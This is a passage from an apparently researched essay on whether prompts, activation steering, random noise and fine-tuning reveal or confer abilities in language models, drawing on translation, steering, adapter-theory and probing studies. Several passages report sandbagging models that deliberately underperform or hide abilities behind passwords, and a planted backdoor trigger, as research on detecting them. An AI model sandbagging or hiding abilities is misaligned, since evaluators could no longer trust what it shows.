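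In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues doubted that the model had learned the language by reading its grammar, as it appeared to have done. They split the grammar book into its translated examples, including word pairs, and its grammatical explanations, then gave each part to a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used a stricter score that also accounts for word order, so their figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

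| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for almost all of its benefit. For translation into English, the examples alone scored slightly higher than the whole book. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but this lead shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues arranged the examples neatly with word-by-word glosses. They also found that a prompt's score closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in it, so the explanations may have helped mainly because they happened to mention some useful words.

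Studies of other languages have largely agreed. For Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, Shaw and colleagues found that a grammar helped but was inadequate by itself, and that translated sentences helped most. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that grammar excerpts hardly helped with Manchu, except with some individual sentences. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), having models reason step by step to get more out of grammatical information made their translations worse.

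This dispute is about which pages of the book helped, and under either view the Kalamang words came from the prompt. The only serious challenge to that is in *MiniMax-01* (2025), which suggests that other companies' models had probably trained on some Kalamang data, because MiniMax's own model scored lowest when no model had any material. If so, part of those models' scores came from revealed knowledge. But a score of 11 can reflect little such knowledge, especially since a model can earn some credit just by copying a person's name.

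Brown and colleagues' remark that a model must learn translation in pretraining is therefore only partly right. The models learned English and how translation generally works in pretraining, but they learned Kalamang from the prompt.

### The skill and the material

To translate using a book, a model needs both the information in it and the skill to find and apply that information. The skill can be limited even when the information is complete. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests this skill with pairs of invented formal languages, giving the models the full grammar each time. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences grew. Typical errors were choosing the wrong word from the target language, inventing a word, and leaving a word untranslated.

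Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, come closest to measuring the skill and the material separately. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to translate other languages with dictionary entries, translated sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. The reward was the similarity of its translation to a reference. They then tested it on Kalamang, which they had kept out of this training, with and without reference material. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores from English into Kalamang were:

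| | Without material | With material |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.147 | 0.256 |
| After training | 0.169 | 0.346 |

Training raised the score by 0.09 when the model had the material and by only 0.02 when it did not. The model evidently got better at using a dictionary and examples but learned almost no Kalamang. Having the material raised the untrained model's score by 0.11 and the trained model's by 0.18. Šnajdr and colleagues also trained and tested versions with one kind of material missing. The score fell to 0.263 without the dictionary and to 0.273 without the translated sentences. It fell only to 0.332 without the grammar passages, much as Aycock and colleagues would have predicted.

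The model could already make some use of the material before the training, so the training did not create the skill from nothing. Šnajdr and colleagues describe the training as "eliciting" the skill and also describe the model as "acquiring" it, and their scores are consistent with either description.

The prompt's effect is much clearer. The original weights already gave the model a disposition to translate Kalamang, to some extent, when it had the book, but not without it, and this is still true after the conversation ends. While the book is in the input, the model and prompt together can do something that the model alone cannot, and the prompt has conferred that ability on the pair. An evaluator can therefore confer an ability without changing the weights. There are even proofs that the right prompt can make a fixed network compute anything.

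Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model for about an hour on the translated sentences from the Kalamang book, and it scored 34.2 on translation into Kalamang with no book in its input. Gemini, with unchanged weights and the whole book in its prompt, scored 34.4. If the sentences conferred an ability on the fine-tuned model, it would be strange to say they merely revealed one in Gemini. The difference is that the fine-tuned model keeps what it learned, whereas Gemini needs the book again every time.

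For an evaluator, the content of a prompt therefore matters more than the fact that it is only a prompt. If the mushroom model passes after seeing examples that show just the answer format, it already knew the families. If it passes only when the prompt describes the families' spores and flesh, the result shows that it can use those descriptions, and anyone who wants the same performance from the same weights will have to supply them.

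## Activation steering: changing a model's internal states and leaving its weights alone

Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal states while it runs. The prompt and weights stay the same, but whether a steered model shows only what it could already do depends on where the vector came from.

### Finding and adding a vector

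As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, and the next layer takes these lists as input. The lists are the model's internal states, or activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

To find a vector for favorable restaurant reviews, a researcher runs the model on many favorable reviews and many hostile ones, records the states at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

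*v* = average state on favorable reviews − average state on hostile reviews.

Whatever the two sets share, such as talk of food and waiters, largely cancels out. When the model later writes a review of its own, the software replaces each state *h* at that layer with

*h* + *mv*,

where *m* sets the strength. If the states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), *v* would be (2, −1). Steering with *m* = 1 would then turn a state of (0, 2) into (2, 1).

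Choosing *m* requires balancing the strength of the steering against the model's competence. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward targets such as a favorable opinion, and separately measured the models' preference for the target and their competence at the task. Preference grew roughly in proportion to *m* at first, then leveled off. Competence was highest with almost no steering and fell as *m* grew. At high *m*, the output could be a string of repeated words and stray symbols.

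Steering also fails fairly often. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering is unreliable for many behaviors and that the size of its effect varies from input to input. It has even failed to bring out an ability in some models that researchers built to hide it. A steered model's failure on a test is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

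### Searching without a target

Subtracting averages works only if the researcher knows which behavior to look for. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, dropped this requirement. They search for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the states at a later layer as much as possible. In a simple version, the search maximizes

Σ ‖later state with *v* − later state without *v*‖²,

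summed over the tokens of a prompt, while the length of *v* stays fixed. An algorithm starts from a random *v* and adjusts it repeatedly to increase the sum. The researcher then runs the search again, requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones, and reads what the model writes with each vector added. Mack's impression was that random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded the model's usual answer. That suggests the search finds directions that the later layers actually use.

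One test gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The prompt included one solved example that showed only the answer. The model also answered without showing any working, and got 11% right. Of 32 vectors found from a single prompt, seven made the model write out its steps. With one of them, the model first gave a wrong answer to the problem above, then worked through the sums and arrived at 99. The same vector raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

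This is good evidence that steering revealed an ability. The search rewarded any large change in the later layer and never used the correct answers, so the model could not have learned arithmetic from it. Prompting the model to show its work might well have revealed the same ability.

Mack and Turner also tested the search on a behavior they had planted. They fine-tuned small models to profess a love of cheese when the first two numbers in a problem were both zero, then ran the search on a problem without those zeros. For each model, one or two of 100 vectors made it talk about cheese anyway. The search can find a hidden behavior, but an evaluator who had tried only 20 vectors could easily have missed this one. Mack and Turner also report failures with subtler planted behaviors.

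A follow-up, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, describes hundreds of vectors at right angles to one another that each make a model write code. Counting the vectors that work is evidently a poor way to estimate how many abilities a model has.

### Small blue circles and women in hats

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used steering to find out when during training a model acquires an ability. They trained small image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Then they asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to treat size and color as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

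The researchers tested saved copies from five training runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. When the researchers strengthened the "blue" component of the internal states, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000.

The steering strengthened the signal for which color to use, but it did not supply a way to combine that color with a small size. If it had, it should also have worked on copies from well before step 6,000, and it didn't. Park and colleagues also tried exaggerating the input by changing the requested color from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), a stronger blue. This worked from about the same step as the steering did. An input alone could therefore draw out the ability without any change to the weights, which is a very clear case of revealing.

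The delay between a model gaining an ability and showing it can be much longer. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, leaving out pictures of women wearing hats. Steering began to produce such pictures after about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still did not do so reliably after 2 million. But most of the evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, and Park and colleagues leave open how far the pattern extends to real data.

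### Random noise

If a model has an ability but something suppresses it, random damage might disable the suppression before it destroys the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, using models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Some were instructed to do badly, and others were trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers added random numbers to the weights rather than to the internal states, so this is not activation steering, but it is also a way to look for suppressed abilities.

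They tried many strengths of noise and compared each model's best noisy score with its score without noise. Models that weren't sandbagging gained at most 14%, and usually much less, while the sandbagging models gained at least 18%, and several more than doubled their scores. In another test, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, was given a note implying that a high score would prevent its release. Without noise, it solved two-thirds of 30 math problems, and two noisy versions solved all of them.

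*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later reported less success with noise, which improved performance only sometimes and unreliably. The effect was much weaker than in models merely prompted to underperform. Noise also could not distinguish sandbagging from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's best performance. This is a serious drawback for detecting deception, but it matters less for deciding whether a capability was revealed or conferred, because the model already had the ability whether it was sandbagging or poorly elicited.

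### Steering base models to reason

Developers train "thinking models" to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of a thinking model's advantage over its base model they could reproduce by steering the base model. They compared thinking models trained with reinforcement learning to ones trained by distillation, which is fine-tuning on another model's written reasoning.

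For each pair of models, the researchers sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per type to push the base model toward the thinking model's next token. In the test, the base model wrote the solution while the thinking model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the thinking model's internal states to select a type of reasoning, then added the matching vector to the base model's states.

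These are the percentage scores for two thinking models that came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains harder competition problems.

| Thinking model's training | Test | Base | Steered base | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
| Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 |
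| Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

Across four pairs of each kind and three tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap to the models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gap to the distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use steps the base model could already perform, whereas distillation taught new steps. They concede that the low figure for distillation might instead mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

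Venhoff and colleagues argue that the thinking model was not simply passing answers to the base model, because steering touched only about 5% to 12% of the tokens in the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, too few to carry the information. But even that few tokens seem enough. Picking one of 15 vectors can convey almost 4 bits, so 30 such choices in a 300-token solution could convey more than 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10.

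Their control experiments are more persuasive. Two of the base models recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 with the correct vectors, but only 20% to 28% with a vector chosen at random from the same set. With random directions in place of the trained vectors, they did worse than with no steering. A handful of fixed vectors, reused across many different problems, also seem unlikely to contain the answer to each.

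The thinking model still decided which step to take and when. As with Gemini and the Kalamang grammar book, the two models together can do something the base model can't do alone. The result is evidence that the base model could already perform the individual steps, but weaker evidence that it could already solve the problems.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, with the original weights frozen and no second model. This raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% when reinforcement learning could change every weight.

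Much of that jump probably came from the answer format and the prompt. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer only if the model boxed it with a particular typesetting command. When Venhoff and colleagues tested the same base model with a different prompt and used a language model to grade the answers, the base model scored 51.9%. Format and prompt may therefore account for roughly 50 of the 73 points. The remaining 20 or so could be revealed ability, conferred ability or some of each.

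Sinii and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that the base models already had the reasoning skills. They acknowledge that this interpretation rests on the working assumption that a steering vector can amplify what is in a network but cannot create anything new. The experiment can't establish that assumption, because the interpretation depends on it.

### The same computation as a changed bias

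The usual reason for the assumption is that steering leaves the weights alone. But the difference between adding a vector and changing a weight is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Many steps inside a neural network multiply the incoming state *h* by a table of weights *W* and then add a fixed list of numbers *b*, called the bias:

output = *Wh* + *b*.

Steering at this point adds *mv*, which gives

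output = *Wh* + *b* + *mv* = *Wh* + (*b* + *mv*).

As Xu and colleagues point out, this is exactly what the network would compute with *b* + *mv* as its bias. If the original network has no bias at that point, *b* is zero and the new bias is just *mv*. Biases are learned in training, so they count as weights in the sense used here. If an engineer saved the new bias in the weight file and published it, nobody who ran the file could tell from its answers whether the change came from steering or fine-tuning. One fine-tuning method, BitFit, trains only the biases.

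This undermines any argument that because steering changes no weights, it must reveal capabilities rather than confer them. By that argument, the same computation would reveal a capability if the vector were stored in a separate file but might confer one if the vector were stored in the weight file. Lewis's analysis of dispositions doesn't settle the matter either. If the vector is part of the stimulus, like a blow to a glass, the original model may have had the disposition all along, but if it is part of the model, it may be the missing property B′.

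The equivalence holds only when the software adds the same vector, at the same strength, to every token. Venhoff and colleagues use the thinking model to determine when to add each vector, so no single bias could replace the vectors. Steering that varies the added vector can still come very close to fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small modules that adjust the vector to the model's current internal state. The modules had 0.04% as many trainable numbers as the model has weights, yet the steered models came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average. If full fine-tuning can confer a capability, a method that gets nearly the same results can probably do so sometimes too.

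In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions between real cities and a place with a code name such as "City 12345". Afterwards, the model could sometimes name the hidden city and answer other questions about it. When they trained with a LoRA adapter, they found that in most of their tasks it did little more than add one fixed vector. Training a vector directly and adding it only where the code name appeared worked at least as well.

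Suppose the hidden city is Tokyo. The original weights already encoded a great deal of information about Tokyo, which the vector used. But the researchers had made up the code name, so nothing in those weights could have connected it with Tokyo. The vector conferred that connection without changing the weights.

### How much a vector can hold

Picking one city out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, and a vector has room for far more. If a vector has 4,096 numbers and the computer stores each in 16 bits, its maximum capacity is

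4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or 8 kilobytes. A model may not be able to use all of this. To see how much it can use, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, froze several models' weights and trained a single vector for each text until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. Some of that was the model's own skill at predicting English, so they also tried strings of random words. There the vector supplied about 4,500 bits on average, or 7% of the maximum.

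Kuratov and colleagues put their vector in front of the input instead of adding it at a layer, so the figure may be different for a steering vector. Still, 4,500 bits could record the answers to more than 1,900 five-option multiple-choice questions. Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for every layer, so their vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, could in principle hold 32 times as much as one. They tested on problems outside the training set, so a stored list of answers is an unlikely explanation, but the vectors had ample room for general methods of solving such problems.

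A vector can have a large capacity without containing any information about the task. Writing down 4,096 random sixteen-bit numbers also takes 65,536 bits, but none of those bits is about mushrooms or arithmetic. Information about the task can enter only when somebody picks the noise that gives the best score. Tice and colleagues in effect chose the best of about 500 noisy versions of each model, which conveys at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. That is enough to specify the answers to four questions with four options each. The selection may help explain why even models that weren't sandbagging gained a little, but it cannot explain how a model goes from solving 20 of 30 math problems to solving all of them.

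Mack and Turner's vectors are similar in this respect. The search never used the right answers, and choosing the best of 32 vectors adds at most 5 bits of information. A vector made by subtracting averages is harder to judge because it depends on the texts used to compute it. For example, the difference between a model's states on a mushroom guide and on a cookbook might carry some of what the guide says.

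If an evaluator in the mushroom example trained a steering vector on the 100 solved questions instead of fine-tuning the weights, a rise from 20% to 80% would be just as ambiguous. A single vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce more than a thousand words, so a vector could easily hold the features of five mushroom families. If random noise produced the same rise, however, the model must already have been able to identify the mushrooms.

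## The untrained network: does counting fine-tuning make every capability trivial?

Before pretraining, GPT-3's weights were random numbers, and its output would have been gibberish. If a model can already do whatever further training would make it do, then GPT-3 could translate French before it had processed a word of it. This is a problem for any definition of capability that counts success after fine-tuning. The argument runs as follows:

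1. A model has a capability if fine-tuning could make it succeed at the task.
2. Fine-tuning could make a network with random weights succeed at nearly any task that a network of its size can do.
3. So a network with random weights has nearly every capability.
4. Fine-tuning could do the same for any trained model of that size, so the word "capability" doesn't distinguish one such model from another.

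The conclusion is absurd, so one of the first two steps must be wrong. Step 2 has a good deal of support, though it may look doubtful because fine-tuning is usually a small adjustment.

### Adapters that can replace a network

LoRA adapters seem too small to turn random weights into anything useful. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved that they can be enough. Suppose each layer of a network multiplies its input by a *D* × *D* table of weights. A LoRA adapter adds to this table the product of a *D* × *R* table and an *R* × *D* table, where *R* is called the rank. For a simple kind of network, suitable adapters and biases can make a frozen network compute exactly what a shallower target network of the same width computes, provided that

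*R* ≥ *D* × (layers in the target ÷ layers in the frozen network),

when the division into layers comes out even. If both networks have width 16, the target has two layers and the frozen network has four, a rank of 8 is enough. The proof requires certain tables to be invertible, but random weights meet this condition with probability 1. Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for slightly simplified transformers, the type of network behind most language models. There the target can be as large as the frozen model, and a rank of half the width suffices.

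The one-layer case shows how this is possible. If the frozen table is *W* and the target's table is *T*, the adapter can be *T* − *W*, so that

*W* + (*T* − *W*) = *T*.

The old weights cancel out. In a deeper network, Zeng and Lee spread the correction over several layers, so each adapter can have a lower rank. In the example with width 16, the adapters contain 4 × 2 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 trainable numbers, compared with 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 in the target's tables. The adapters could therefore hold the whole target network, and almost any random frozen weights would work. By Lewis's standard this is a clear case of conferring a capability, because the frozen weights were at most a small part of the cause.

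The theorem shows that suitable adapters exist, but not whether training would find them or how many examples that would take. Which weights are trained also matters. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, then with probability 1 no adjustment to the later layers can exactly reproduce even a one-layer target.

### Random layers that do arithmetic

In Zeng and Lee's proof, the random weights contribute nothing in particular. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, found cases in which they do contribute. They built transformers with two layers of random weights and left those layers untrained. They trained only the input layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final list into a prediction. The width is the length of these lists. The percentages of correct answers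 on test questions were:

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding the value paired with a marker in a list | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100.0 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

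Zhong and Andreas conclude that some capabilities are present in transformers before any training. In their interpretation, wide random layers perform many computations at once, and the trained input layer steers the network toward a small set of directions in which the useful ones happen to take place. The parentheses task supports this best. It has only four tokens, and the network still scored 100% when the researchers trained just the 8,192 numbers that represent those tokens in the input and output layers and left the millions in the other layers frozen.

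The remainder task is less convincing. After training, the input layer had arranged the numbers from 0 to 198 in circles. Adding numbers arranged this way is like turning a clock hand, which gives the remainder without a separate step. Training therefore supplied a good part of the method, so the claim that the random network could already add seems too strong.

Random layers also did badly at tasks that require storing a lot of information. When the task was to memorize arbitrary associations between numbers, a fully trained transformer learned 80% of them and one with random layers learned 5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trained parameters predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million, but the text it generated was mostly grammatical nonsense. Step 2 is therefore more plausible when fine-tuning can change every weight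 than when it can change only the input and output layers.

### The same objection to prompting

Harding and Sharadin avoid step 1 because they do not count fine-tuning, but a similar argument applies to prompts. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program made of instructions such as "write 1" or "jump to another line if this cell is 0". The transformer carries out the program by writing down each step. Depending on the prompt, the same transformer can add numbers or, in principle, play chess.

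Qiu and colleagues chose the weights for this purpose and assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited room to write, so their proof does not apply to an arbitrary model. Hsu and Lai's *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) removed the need for special weights. It uses soft prompts, which are series of vectors that need not correspond to words. For almost any random choice of weights in a one-layer transformer, and any function in a broad class of continuous functions, some soft prompt makes the transformer approximate that function.

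Their soft prompt works much like a table of known values. Suppose the prompt encodes *n* points *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub> and the function's values there, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*n*</sub>. For a new input *x*, the transformer outputs approximately

Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, with *w*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(−‖*x* − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>‖² / 2*h*²),

which is an average of the stored values that gives more weight to nearby points. The number *h* sets what counts as nearby. Greater accuracy requires more points and so a longer prompt. For a reasonably smooth function of two variables, halving the error bound takes about four times as many points, and with ten variables it takes about 64 times as many. The untrained network supplies a way of averaging, and the prompt supplies everything specific to the function.

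Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, applies the idea to fine-tuning, arguing that a base model with the fine-tuning data in its prompt can approximate the tuned model's output probabilities as closely as one likes. The proof assumes unlimited computing resources and a base model that can simulate any computer program. The second assumption is a large one, because showing that some transformer with suitable weights can simulate any program doesn't show that a particular base model can do so with the weights it has.

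Sharma also estimates the data needed to match the tuned model's next-token probabilities in a single context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an error of 0.1, the main term of the estimate is 50,000 / 0.1² = 5 million examples. In this version of the proof, the examples are samples of the tuned model's own output, so reproducing their frequencies doesn't show that the base model could do the task beforehand.

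So the prompt version of step 1, that a model has a capability if some input would make it succeed, fails even if fine-tuning is excluded. Harding and Sharadin face this problem because they allow any procedure for turning a question into a prompt. A procedure could compute 23 + 34 itself and write "the answer is 57" in the prompt. They can reply that the model is copying instead of trying to add, but this reply doesn't work for Qiu and colleagues' transformer, which does carry out the addition. People say that a laptop can play chess, meaning that it can run a chess program, but nobody would infer that a new laptop contains one.

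### Locke's objection and Leibniz's marble

John Locke raised the same difficulty about human knowledge in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Some of his contemporaries held that people are born with certain principles in their minds, such as that nothing can both be and not be. Locke observed that young children show no sign of knowing this. If defenders of innate principles mean only that children have the capacity to learn them, he argued, then every truth anyone learns is innate, because people must have had the capacity to learn it. Their view would then differ from their opponents' only in wording.

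Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in his *New Essays on Human Understanding* (finished around 1704). A sculptor can carve any figure from a uniform block of marble, so there is no reason to say that any particular figure is already in it. But if the block has veins that mark out the shape of Hercules, then Hercules is in some sense innate in the marble, even though the sculptor must work to uncover the veins and polish away what hides them.

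On this view, a random network is like the uniform block and a pretrained one is like the veined block. Both may need training, but only the pretrained network already favors the result. This improves on step 1 because it replaces the question of whether training could produce a capability with whether the model was specially suited to it. It also fits Zhong and Andreas's experiment, in which even random layers turned out to favor some results.

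But Leibniz's comparison distinguishes an inclination from a bare possibility better than it distinguishes an inclination from an ability. A model that is ready to learn a skill does not yet have it, just as a block of marble with the right veins is not yet a statue. Evaluators also need a way to detect this readiness, and most replies to the trivialization objection in effect propose one.

### Limits on data, compute and parameters

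Each universality result requires large resources, such as adapters larger than the target network or a prompt with millions of examples. An evaluator could therefore count fine-tuning only up to a limit, such as 100 examples, an hour of computing or 10,000 trainable parameters. This would rule out most of the absurd cases, since 100 examples won't turn random weights into GPT-3.

Any such limit is arbitrary, however. If 100 examples are allowed, it is hard to see why the 101st should turn a revealed capability into a conferred one. More seriously, the same limit is too generous for some tasks and too strict for others. A hundred examples can teach a model five mushroom families but not Finnish. A limit low enough to prevent the model from learning the families might also prevent evaluators from undoing thorough refusal training in a model that already knew them.

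Counting trainable numbers does no better. The random network needed only 8,192 of them to balance parentheses, and Kuratov and colleagues' experiments suggest that half as many can store the answers to well over a thousand multiple-choice questions. A limit on computation penalizes larger models. Training on each example takes roughly ten times as much computation for a model with ten times the weights, so the larger model would get about a tenth as many examples under the same limit, whatever it already knew. Lawmakers also set computation thresholds, but their purpose is to draw a line that regulators can administer.

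### Comparison with an untrained network

Researchers who study models' internal states faced this problem before it became pressing for fine-tuning. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from those states, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the model may have represented the property, or the probe may have learned the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task whose answers the model could not contain. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might always be number 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

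selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested the states of ELMo, an early language model. A simple linear probe labelled 97.2% of words with the right part of speech and 71.2% with their randomly assigned tag, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more powerful probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The more powerful probe's high score on real parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the more powerful probe could learn almost any set of labels.

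Control tasks can also make a limit less arbitrary. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the more powerful probe's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed, but its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, which gives an evaluator a reason to prefer the smaller probe. However, no single setting worked for every task. Cutting the number of training sentences helped with parts of speech but badly hurt accuracy on a task about grammatical links between words.

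An evaluator could do something similar in the mushroom example by inventing five families with made-up features. If the model learns the invented families from 100 examples as well as it learns the real ones, its 80% score on the real ones is no evidence of earlier knowledge. If the invented families are much harder to learn, that suggests the model already knew something about the real ones. The comparison is fair only if the invented families are otherwise equally easy to learn, and they might not be, because false descriptions of mushrooms could be especially hard to learn for a model that knows the real ones.

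Another approach is to give an untrained network the same 100 examples and credit the pretrained model with the difference. Hewitt and Liang's results show that this can underestimate a trained model. They kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe then scored 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. But the probe was also better at memorizing random tags from the untrained layers, scoring about 75.7%, compared with 65.2% on the trained layer. The part-of-speech scores were probably close because the untrained layers made it easier to recognize each word and look up its usual part of speech.

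The comparison can also overestimate a trained model, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, inadvertently showed. They froze GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and trained a soft prompt to make it name parts of speech. They did the same with a copy whose weights they had replaced with random ones, and then repeated both experiments with an arbitrary tag for each word. The percentages correct were:

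| | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real parts of speech | 94.3 | 13.1 |
| Arbitrary tags | 74.5 | 7.7 |

On real parts of speech, the random network did hardly better than always choosing the most common tag, which would score 12.6%. But pretraining also gave GPT-2 an advantage of almost 67 points on arbitrary tags, which it could not have known because the researchers had just made them up. Pretraining had evidently made the network much easier to teach, so outperforming an untrained network is not enough to show that GPT-2 already knew the parts of speech.

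This result makes control tasks harder to interpret too. Li and colleagues point out that success on a control task depends on both the model's internal states and the method of reading them, so subtracting 74.5 from 94.3 does not isolate what GPT-2 knew about grammar. The control score shows how much the soft prompt could have learned by memorizing words, but the prompt may have relied less on memorization when real grammatical knowledge was available. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, accordingly treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

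A control also has to match the shortcut it is meant to exclude. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still did better, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence against the position shortcut, but not against shortcuts that researchers haven't identified.

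### Success on new material

Evaluators could instead require the tuned model to succeed on examples that were not in its training set, so that they don't mistake memorized answers for an ability. This works in one of Zhong and Andreas's experiments, where a random network with only its output layer trained got 47.9% of the training sums right but only 0.4% of the new ones.

But when they trained the input layer too, the network got every new sum right. It had learned a rule from the training sums that also covered the new ones. Success on new questions can therefore show that a model learned something general, but not that it had the rule before training. The mushroom test has the same weakness, since the 100 examples covered the features that distinguish all five families.

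A stricter test would use facts that the training examples do not imply, for example by fine-tuning on four mushroom families and testing on the fifth. This is more promising for collections of separate facts than for skills. Knowing the mushrooms in one family helps little with identifying those in another, but a few hundred sums may be enough to teach all of addition, leaving no separate part to test.

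### Capability as a matter of degree

One might accept that every network has every capability to some degree. A random network would have very little of the ability to translate Finnish, because it would need an enormous amount of training, while a pretrained model that needs ten examples would have much more. This avoids an arbitrary limit and keeps the word "capability" useful, because models would still differ in how much of each capability they had. Zeng and Lee's theory supports the basic idea, since it shows that a frozen network needs adapters of lower rank when its weights are closer to the target's. In their experiments, pretraining reduced the rank required.

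It is less clear what the degree should measure. The random network that learned to balance parentheses needed few trained parameters but a steady supply of new examples. Another model might learn a task from ten examples but need changes to millions of parameters. The same models can therefore rank differently depending on whether we measure data, computation or trained parameters. One attempt at a better scale is Donoway and colleagues' excess description length, which measures in bits how much generalizable information a model takes in from its training data.

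Even a perfect measure of how much training a model needs would not show whether the training mostly revives an ability or creates a new one. Suppose two people each need a month of lessons to pass a Finnish exam, and they get the same score. One spoke Finnish as a child and has forgotten most of it, while the other has never heard it but is unusually good at languages. The lessons mostly revive the first person's Finnish, but they teach the second person Finnish for the first time. Only the first person is likely to start using words that the lessons never mentioned.

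## Models built with a hidden capability

When a model fails a test and then passes it after more training, usually nobody knows for certain what it could do beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model. They then know the ability is there and can see which methods bring it out.

### Locking an ability behind a password

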